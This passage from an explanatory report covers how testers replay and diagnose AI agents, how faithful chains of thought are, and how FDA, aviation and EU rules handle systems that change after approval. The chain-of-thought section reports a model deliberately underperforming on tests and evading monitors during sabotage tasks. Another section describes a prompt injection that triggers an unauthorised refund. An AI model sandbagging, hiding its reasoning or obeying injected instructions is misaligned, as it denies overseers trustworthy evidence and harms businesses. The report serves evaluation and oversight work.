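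Pakhomov and Nijkamp encountered a similar problem in data on attacks against agents. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but this mostly reflects the benchmark's design, which placed the attack in a service reply in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The figure therefore does little to show that these replies are especially dangerous.

### Returning to the decision

Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle 45 days after delivery. The policy allows 30 days, but the agent pays. Its memory contains a note recommending leniency after late deliveries, and this kettle arrived late. A tester can find out whether the note mattered in four steps:

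1. Recover the version from the version record, along with the exact text that the model received at each step.
2. Replay the run with the recorded tool replies and check that it matches the original.
3. Return to the step where the agent decided to pay, and let it decide again 20 times.
4. Replace the note and let the agent decide another 20 times.

The reruns need a simulated payment tool, or they will send out real money.

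In the second step, the tester has to compare the replay with the original run, because comparing two replays can hide an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-run states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The final grade never changed, so a tester who compared only final results would have missed the problem. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Also saving that position removed all the differences. A fixed script made the decisions in this test, so the test doesn't show how much such errors affect a language model.

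An exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the model's output as the one thing that replay can't hold constant, and proposes reporting how often the replayed model chooses the recorded action.

The tester can stop each rerun after the next decision or let it continue to the end. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) changes only the text the model sees at one decision, because a full rerun costs more and may diverge later for unrelated reasons. Stopping early misses cases where the agent plans a refund and then decides against it. If the rerun continues, someone has to supply the customer's replies. The method in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays the user's original messages after changing one of the model's, which keeps the comparison controlled, though a real customer might have answered differently.

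The step to return to isn't always obvious. Shah's example is a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier.

Reruns can locate that decision. Suppose the kettle run gives these results:

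| Agent decides again from | Refund granted in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 13 |
| Reading its notes and making a plan | 14 |
| Calling the payment tool | 20 |

Restarting from the lookup changes the outcome in seven reruns, but only because the agent also has to make its plan again. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step from which restarting still clearly changes the outcome, which here is the plan. That step is the last chance to avoid the refund, but the best place for a repair may be much earlier, such as the day the agent saved the note. Shah tested the rule only on small artificial models with a known answer.

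### Estimating the effect of one note

The agent granted the refund in 14 of 20 reruns with the note in its prompt. Suppose it does so in only 2 of 20 when the tester replaces the note with an unrelated one of the same length. (Deleting the note would also shorten the prompt, which might have an effect of its own.) The estimated effect is

14/20 − 2/20 = 60 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 77 points. If the note made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in 4,000 such experiments. The note almost certainly matters, but its effect could be half the estimate. With 100 reruns of each kind and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 11 points either way. The original run shouldn't count as one of the reruns, since the tester chose it because it ended in a refund.

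The 70% rate applies only when the agent has retrieved this note. If its memory search finds the note for only one in ten tickets like this one, the overall chance of a refund is about 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10%, or 16%. The experiment also can't prove that the note caused this particular refund, because up to one in seven of the refunds granted with the note might have happened without it.

The result also does not show how the note works inside the model. The model may be following the advice, reacting to the word "refund", or trusting anything that comes from its own memory. The source of a statement can strongly affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points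 more often. The tester can vary the note in similar ways, such as by rewording it or presenting it as a message from staff.

The note may also have effects that remain after the tester removes it. If it led the agent to write "customer clearly right" in this customer's record last month, the reruns without the note still include that record, so they underestimate the note's total effect. To measure the total, the tester has to go back to a point before the agent saved the note. The damage from earlier mistakes can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a corrected copy of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on the results of earlier attempts.

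### When two notes work together

Testing a single note can mislead if another note interacts with it. Suppose the memory also contains a note that refunds earn high ratings. The table shows the share of reruns in which the agent grants the refund, for two ways the notes might combine.

| Notes in the prompt | If both are needed | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only the leniency note | 10% | 70% |
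| Only the ratings note | 10% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

If both notes are needed, replacing either one lowers the rate by 60 points, so each appears responsible for the whole effect. If either note alone is enough, replacing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

Shah handles interactions between steps of a run with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It adds the elements in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. For the leniency note this gives

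½ × (70 − 10) + ½ × (70 − 70) = 30 points

if either note is enough. It also gives 30 points if both are needed. The credit is the same, but the repairs differ, since the shop can delete one note in the first column's case and has to delete both in the other. The full table is therefore more useful than the Shapley values when there are only two notes. With ten notes there are 1,024 combinations, and Shah's program samples random orders instead of trying them all.

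Testing many notes one at a time also produces false alarms, so the Holm–Bonferroni correction is useful here too.

### Searching the version history

The shop may instead want to know why the agent got worse. Suppose it failed on 5% of tickets last month and fails on 10% now, and the version record lists 16 changes in between. The tester can restore the version from just after the eighth change and measure its failure rate. If the rate is still 5%, the harmful change came later, and if it is 10%, the change was among the first eight. Each test halves the list, so four tests are enough to find the change. Programmers use the same method to find the edit that broke a program.

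One test per round is usually enough for ordinary software, but an agent needs a statistical test in each round, and that test can give the wrong answer. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 10% rate with a 5% chance of error takes about 290 runs, each on a different ticket. The chance that all four rounds give the right answer is then 0.95⁴, or 81%. To raise this to 95%, the tester needs about 540 runs per round, or roughly 2,150 in total.

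A wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half of the list. Suppose the eleventh change caused the problem, but bad luck makes version 8 appear to fail 10% of the time. The tester then tries versions 4, 6 and 7, finds them all healthy, and blames the eighth change. Retesting version 8 would expose the mistake, so it is worth retesting the versions just before and after the change that the search identifies.

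The search needs far fewer reruns if the change shows up clearly on a single ticket. If the agent grants the late kettle refund 10% of the time before the change and 70% afterwards, a round of 20 reruns gives the wrong answer less than 0.2% of the time. Four rounds take 80 reruns. This finds the change that affected the kettle ticket, but a different change may have caused most of the other failures.

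Halving also assumes that a single change caused the whole rise in failures. The complaints about Claude Code had three overlapping causes, which affected different users on different dates. If two changes each add 2.5 points to the refund agent's failure rate, raising it from 5% to 10%, versions with only the first change fail 7.5% of the time. A test designed to separate 5% from 10% may classify those versions as either good or bad, and the search finds at most one of the two changes. Changes can also interact: a new instruction may do no harm until a later model update, in which case the search identifies only the update.

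The tester can check for other causes by removing the suspected change from the current version and adding it alone to the old one. If removing it lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5% and adding it raises the rate from 5% to 10%, this change is enough to explain the decline. If the rate moves only part of the way, the tester has to keep looking for other causes.

Some intermediate versions may no longer exist, for example because the provider has withdrawn a model. Memory can also make the cause hard to isolate, because an agent that learns from similar tickets tends to save similar notes. If any one of them is enough to cause the failures, no single note is solely responsible. The number of changes is manageable, since an agent that saves 50 notes a day makes about 1,500 changes in a month, which would take 11 rounds of halving to search.

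### Can the agent explain itself?

Asking the agent why it acted takes far less computation than running it 40 times. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, seems to show how they reached a decision. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that drove the action, but an unfaithful explanation can still be sensible. For example, the agent might correctly write that the kettle arrived cracked and give that as its reason for paying, when it paid because of the note in its memory.

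In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought were faithful by adding correct or incorrect hints to questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by type of hint. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for answers suggested by a user and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. A model's family and training predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

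A keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. A shop that stores only the agent's final message may therefore lose the most informative part of the agent's account. These percentages depend on how acknowledgements are counted, though. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for some kinds of hint the methods agreed little more often than chance.

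Other researchers test the reasoning directly by changing or removing steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) divides faithfulness into whether a step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient to produce it. It also cites a finding that training models only on whether their answers are correct lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing, and it is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. The decrease is "substantial", according to the model's documentation as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra controls its chain of thought better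 than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests that told the model to hide. It found no sign of secret reasoning encoded in ordinary text and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. An honest-looking explanation from Astra is weaker evidence than the same explanation from a model that is bad at controlling what it writes.

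The shop can test its agent's explanations with the reruns it already has. If the agent granted the refund 14 times with the note present, the tester can count how many of those 14 explanations mention the note. The tester can also remove the reason the agent gives. If the agent says it paid because the kettle was cracked, the tester changes the message to say that the kettle is intact but the customer dislikes the colour. If the agent still pays just as often, the crack wasn't the reason.

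### Finding the step that caused a failure

Long runs are hard for people to diagnose. Huo and colleagues point out that an early mistake may not show until dozens of steps later, when many other decisions depend on it. Researchers have therefore asked whether language models can find the faulty step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard dataset, Who&When, built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before discussing them. The best method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

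Recent models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the labelled step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of long logs, which average 29. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of 28 logs, so the best and worst models may differ by four logs. The experts' doubts also make it unclear how high a perfect diagnoser would score.

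A method can score well at finding the faulty step by using a shortcut. In Who&When Pro, a larger dataset that *ReCast* (2026) describes, researchers made 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, the inserted error leaves no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay to test 257 failed runs and found a point where the run could still be rescued in only 39, so many failures may not have a single faulty step to find.

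Rerunning the agent avoids the need for labels. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 failures that the agents repeated reliably. Another model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. They then reset the environment to that step, and the original agent continued from the new action five times.

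The score subtracts the success rate of five more reruns that start at the same step but keep the agent's original action. This comparison matters because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 points. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and for 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. In one run, the agent had paid compensation for late deliveries, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five reruns. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the preceding refund. None of the five reruns with that change succeeded,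 compared with three of five with the original refund.

A repair can work without identifying the original cause of the failure. Many successful repairs made the agent open a document that it had skipped, but didn't show why it had skipped it. The diagnoses also varied between runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them. A shop that relies on a model's diagnosis should ask for it more than once and then try the repair.

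A model that explains failures well may still be bad at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live, with one chance to intervene before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished failures but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The other three models in this comparison showed no clear difference between diagnosing failures and watching live.

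### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its words. Zheng and colleagues recorded activations while small open models read the logs of failed runs. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the faulty step from these activations. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. On long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

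Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the faulty step that does not appear in their answers. However, the probe had the advantage of being trained on labelled failures, unlike the prompted model. Part of what the probe learned could be where in a log the labelled step usually falls. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers found parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and used them to steer the parts that produce the answer. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short logs to 30.2%.

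In these experiments, a model reads about another system's failure and gives a single answer, so they don't explain why an agent made its own decisions over 50 steps. Even a complete account of one decision inside the model would leave out much of such a run, because information also passes through saved notes, tool replies and the order database. A probe can show that the model's activations encoded the 30-day limit when it planned the refund, but testing whether that information affected the plan requires an intervention. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its activations. For now, rerunning the agent with one element changed is the more practical way to explain its behaviour over many steps.

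### Is explanation necessary for reliability?

A measured failure rate doesn't depend on understanding the agent. If 300 random tickets produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, whether or not anyone has a persuasive explanation of how the agent makes its decisions.

The shop needs to explain the agent's behaviour when it wants to rely on old evidence in a new situation. Suppose reruns show that the agent fails when a database writes dates as "Jan 15, 2025". The shop can then predict trouble with a new courier that uses this format before any customer is affected. It could not predict this from the failure rate on past tickets. Littlewood and colleagues' method for reusing a previous version's record also requires a justified belief that the new version is no worse. Knowing what caused the old failures, and that the update does not change those causes, is one of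 the few ways to justify this belief without testing the new version in full.

Such predictions can be wrong, but they are easy to check. If the shop expects the new date format to cause failures, it can run 20 tickets in each format before connecting the courier. It should repeat the check after a model update, because a new model may read dates correctly or respond differently to the same note. An explanation of the refund agent's behaviour also applies only to the version that produced that behaviour.

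## How regulators approve systems that change after approval

Test results describe one version of a system, but a regulator's approval may have to cover the system for years. The regulator can approve a single fixed version and require separate evidence for each new version before use. It can also approve a described range of changes in advance, or let the provider change the system and require a new assessment after a significant change.

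Aviation regulators mostly rely on freezing the system, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to medical devices in advance, and the EU's AI Act relies mainly on reassessment after changes. These approaches overlap. The FDA also normally expects a new application after a significant change, and the AI Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider planned them in advance.

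Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort emergency patients into five levels of urgency. The agent reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs, looks up the medical record and assigns a level. Its provider updates the model every month, and the agent writes notes to its memory every day. One evening it writes, "Chest pain in young patients after sport is usually muscular."

### The FDA's change control plan

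Companies usually need the FDA's permission to sell a medical device in the US, and they need it again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that changes every month could therefore need a new application each month. To avoid this, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

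The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024) and the current text in August 2025. Under the current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts. The last column shows what each part might contain for the triage agent.

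| Part | What it covers | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the company plans to make | Retrain the model each month on recent cases; accept readings from a new brand of oxygen sensor |
| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and introduce each change | Which cases to use for training and testing, how many urgent patients the agent may rate too low, and how to install or withdraw an update |
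| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Whether retraining could make the agent worse for elderly patients, and whether the tests would show it |

The impact assessment also has to consider the changes together. Suppose retraining makes the agent rely more on oxygen readings, and the new sensor reads slightly too high. Each change might pass its own test, but together they could cause the agent to miss patients who are short of oxygen.

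The protocol sets the pass mark in advance, and the company can't use the plan to release an update that misses it. If the agent may rate no more than 1% of urgent patients too low, even a test with no such errors needs about 300 urgent cases to show that it meets the limit. A hospital that sees ten such patients a day collects 300 cases in a month, which is too few to test each age group separately.

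A plan can't change what the device is for, for example by turning a triage agent into one that decides who can go home. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding. The guidance applies to all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo classification for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

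The FDA accepted such plans before it finalised the guidance. In February 2020, for example, it authorised a heart ultrasound program that guides the user's hand, with a plan for future modifications, according to its 2021 action plan for AI software. But a plan may only cover retraining in the company's laboratory, with each version frozen before release, so having one doesn't show that a device keeps learning in use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had cleared so far typically had algorithms locked before sale.

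The guidance allows software to learn in use, because a plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. This does not show that any authorised device works this way. A hospital that wants to know about a particular product should ask whether updates happen without human review, and whether its copy can become different from other hospitals' copies.

### Fixed and learning systems in aviation

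The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (first version 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control.

For learned AI, the designer provides safety evidence before the system enters use and monitors it afterwards. The designer can collect data in flight and use it to train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often a company can issue updates, and wants methods that require work in proportion to the size of the revision.

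AI that keeps learning changes too often for anyone to qualify each version, so the evidence would have to be about the learning process itself. The FAA doesn't yet offer a way to do this. It treats such systems as a research topic, warns that they may learn something inaccurate or get worse, and suggests that they may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

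A language-model agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. The roadmap describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic", but a frozen triage agent that samples its tokens is fixed but not deterministic. The FAA probably didn't mean to exclude such agents, since the same document calls for testing tools that suit "the stochastic nature of AI".

Similarly, Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, in which a model keeps training during operation. Even for frozen models, EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which are for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

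EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, that the proposal does not permit online learning "in certified environments". Developers would train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. A second proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules.

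In 2026 the agency also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that operate without a person present. The announcement doesn't mention online learning. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't imply that the agency has changed its position on online learning, because a developer can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installing it in an aircraft.

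### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. *Article 3* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines this as demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements for high-risk AI. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

The same article defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A provider that planned for monthly retraining in that assessment therefore has a good argument that an ordinary monthly update isn't a substantial modification.

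The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold than the definition, which requires that a change actually affect compliance. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, is enough to require a new assessment. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles. Still, a provider that waits for proof of non-compliance before reassessing an update is taking a legal risk.

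The recital also covers systems that continue to "learn", which it explains as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Article 43 makes this exemption binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach, but the AI Act has no separate document equivalent to the FDA's three-part plan.

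Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop.

The note about chest pain could cause a feedback loop. The agent gives a young footballer low priority, so he waits for hours and goes home without a heart test. His record shows no heart problem, so it seems to confirm the note when the agent reviews the day's cases, and the next footballer waits too. To break the loop, the hospital could test a random sample of low-priority patients, or check whether patients who left later needed treatment elsewhere.

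These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new start dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

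The triage agent could belong to both groups, because Annex III names emergency patient triage and such software is often also a medical device. Its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. Installing the agent before the deadline may not avoid the duties for long, since the Act also applies to older high-risk systems once their design changes significantly, and a monthly update could be such a change.

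### Which changes each approach would catch

The table applies the three approaches to the triage agent. Aviation regulators have no authority over hospitals, so their column shows what would happen if a health regulator copied their approach. The FDA column assumes that the FDA treats the agent as a medical device and has authorised a plan to retrain it monthly.

| Change | Frozen versions only (aviation) | Advance approval (FDA) | Reassessment (AI Act) |
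|---|---|---|---|
| Planned monthly retraining | New safety evidence for each version | No new application if the update follows the plan | No new assessment if the original one covered it |
| Replacing the model with another company's | New safety evidence | Probably a new application, since the plan covers only retraining | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| Letting the agent decide who can go home | New approval | New application | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
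| Daily note on how to judge patients | Not allowed if it counts as learning | Unclear unless the plan covers it | Unclear unless the provider determined it in advance |

None of the three would treat a change in the mix of patients as a new version of the agent. If a flu outbreak doubles the number of elderly patients, only monitoring the agent in use can show whether it is making more mistakes.

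Even the monthly update can be hard to classify. The agent may depend on a general-purpose model from another company, and the AI Act sets separate duties for providers of those models. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has studied when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. One approach directly compares the model's behaviour before and after the change, using either its overall capabilities or its answers to individual questions. The other uses proxies based on how the developer altered the model.

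By comparing individual answers, a regulator can find changes that an average hides. Suppose the old and new models each assign the wrong level of urgency to 50 of the same 1,000 patients. Their scores are identical, but if they make mistakes on none of the same patients, 100 people get a different level of urgency from the new model.

The provider also has to decide which hospital's memory to use when testing an update. Each hospital has its own notes, so if 40 hospitals use the agent, one new model creates 40 new configurations.

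### Is a memory entry a change to the system?

Each new note changes the agent's configuration. It is less clear whether the law treats a note as a change to the system, because the regulators wrote mainly about models and software, and a note looks like data.

A provider could argue that the agent's memory is like any other hospital database, and that a triage program doesn't become a new product each time a nurse adds a patient's record. The model's weights and the code that reads the notes stay the same. EASA's wording, taken literally, supports this view, since it requires only that "the model" is frozen.

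But the note about chest pain changes the urgency level the agent assigns to patients it has never seen, just as retraining on the same cases might. The European Commission's phrase about automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions fits this change well and doesn't mention weights. The FAA's distinction also depends on whether the system adapts in operation, as an agent that writes its own guidance does.

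The first argument is stronger for facts about one patient, and the second is stronger for general lessons. The note "This patient is allergic to penicillin" should affect only that patient's care, while "Patients from this nursing home exaggerate their pain" affects everyone who lives there. If it is unclear which kind a note is, the hospital can find out by rerunning past cases with and without it. If unrelated patients' levels change, the hospital should treat the note as a change to the system, whichever file it is in.

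Even if a note counts as a change, it may not be a substantial modification. A note that makes the agent ask one more question probably doesn't affect compliance, but a hundred such notes might. The Act's definition doesn't include a way to assess the combined effect of small changes.

Planning for the notes in advance is difficult too. A plan that states only that "the agent will learn from experience" is too vague for anyone to assess the effects. The provider can instead specify limits on the memory. For example, notes could be allowed to raise a patient's urgency rating but never lower it, with software outside the agent enforcing the rule. This would block the chest pain note. The agent could still do harm by rating so many patients as urgent that the truly urgent ones wait longer, so the plan would also need to limit how many patients the notes can move up.

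It is also unclear who made the change. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The provider built the memory but may never see the notes, and the hospital supplied the cases but didn't choose what the agent learned from them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, covers substantial modification together with the "value chain", the companies and users that share responsibility for a system. Until regulators settle the question, the contract between provider and hospital should state who reviews the notes.

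### The case for and against freezing

When an agent is frozen, a test from March still applies in September if the patients are similar, and an inspector can compare hashes to confirm that nothing has changed. After an accident, investigators can test the version involved instead of trying to reconstruct what the agent had learned by that day. Aviation regulators don't yet have a method for proving that a learning process is safe, and freezing the agent means they don't need one.

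The case against freezing an agent is that its known faults go uncorrected. Suppose the agent sees 200 patients a day, and the provider has an update that would cut the rate of wrong urgency levels by half a percentage point. If approval takes six months, about 180 patients get a wrong level that the update would have prevented. Medicine and hospitals also change, so a frozen agent may not recognise a new infection and may keep sending patients to a clinic that has closed.

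The length of the approval process matters a lot. Suppose one update in ten is harmful and raises the error rate by five percentage points for the 60 days before anyone notices, while the other nine each bring the half-point improvement. Suppose also that a review would catch every harmful update.

| Policy | Expected extra wrong levels per update |
|---|---|
| Release without review | 60 |
| Review for one month | 27 |
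| Review for six months | 162 |

With these invented figures, review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 67 days. The calculation counts every mistake equally, though sending a heart attack patient to the back of the queue is far worse than seeing a sprained ankle too soon. If harmful updates tend to cause the worst mistakes, a longer review is justified. This trade-off is the best argument for advance approval, in which the regulator agrees on the test beforehand so the provider can run it as soon as an update is ready.

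Much of the case against freezing is about slow approval. A system can stay frozen between releases and still improve every month, as the FAA allows for learned AI. The triage agent could do this by writing its daily notes to a queue that it can't read. Clinicians would review the notes, and the provider would test the approved ones together with the next model update, so the agent would learn only through tested versions.

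The hospital would lose the benefit of same-day learning. Some facts, such as a CT scanner breakdown, need to reach the agent at once. Staff could enter these in a separate list with fixed fields and expiry dates, and the provider could test in advance how the agent responds to each type of entry. A lesson about which patients have a serious illness would still have to wait for the next release, even if it is correct.
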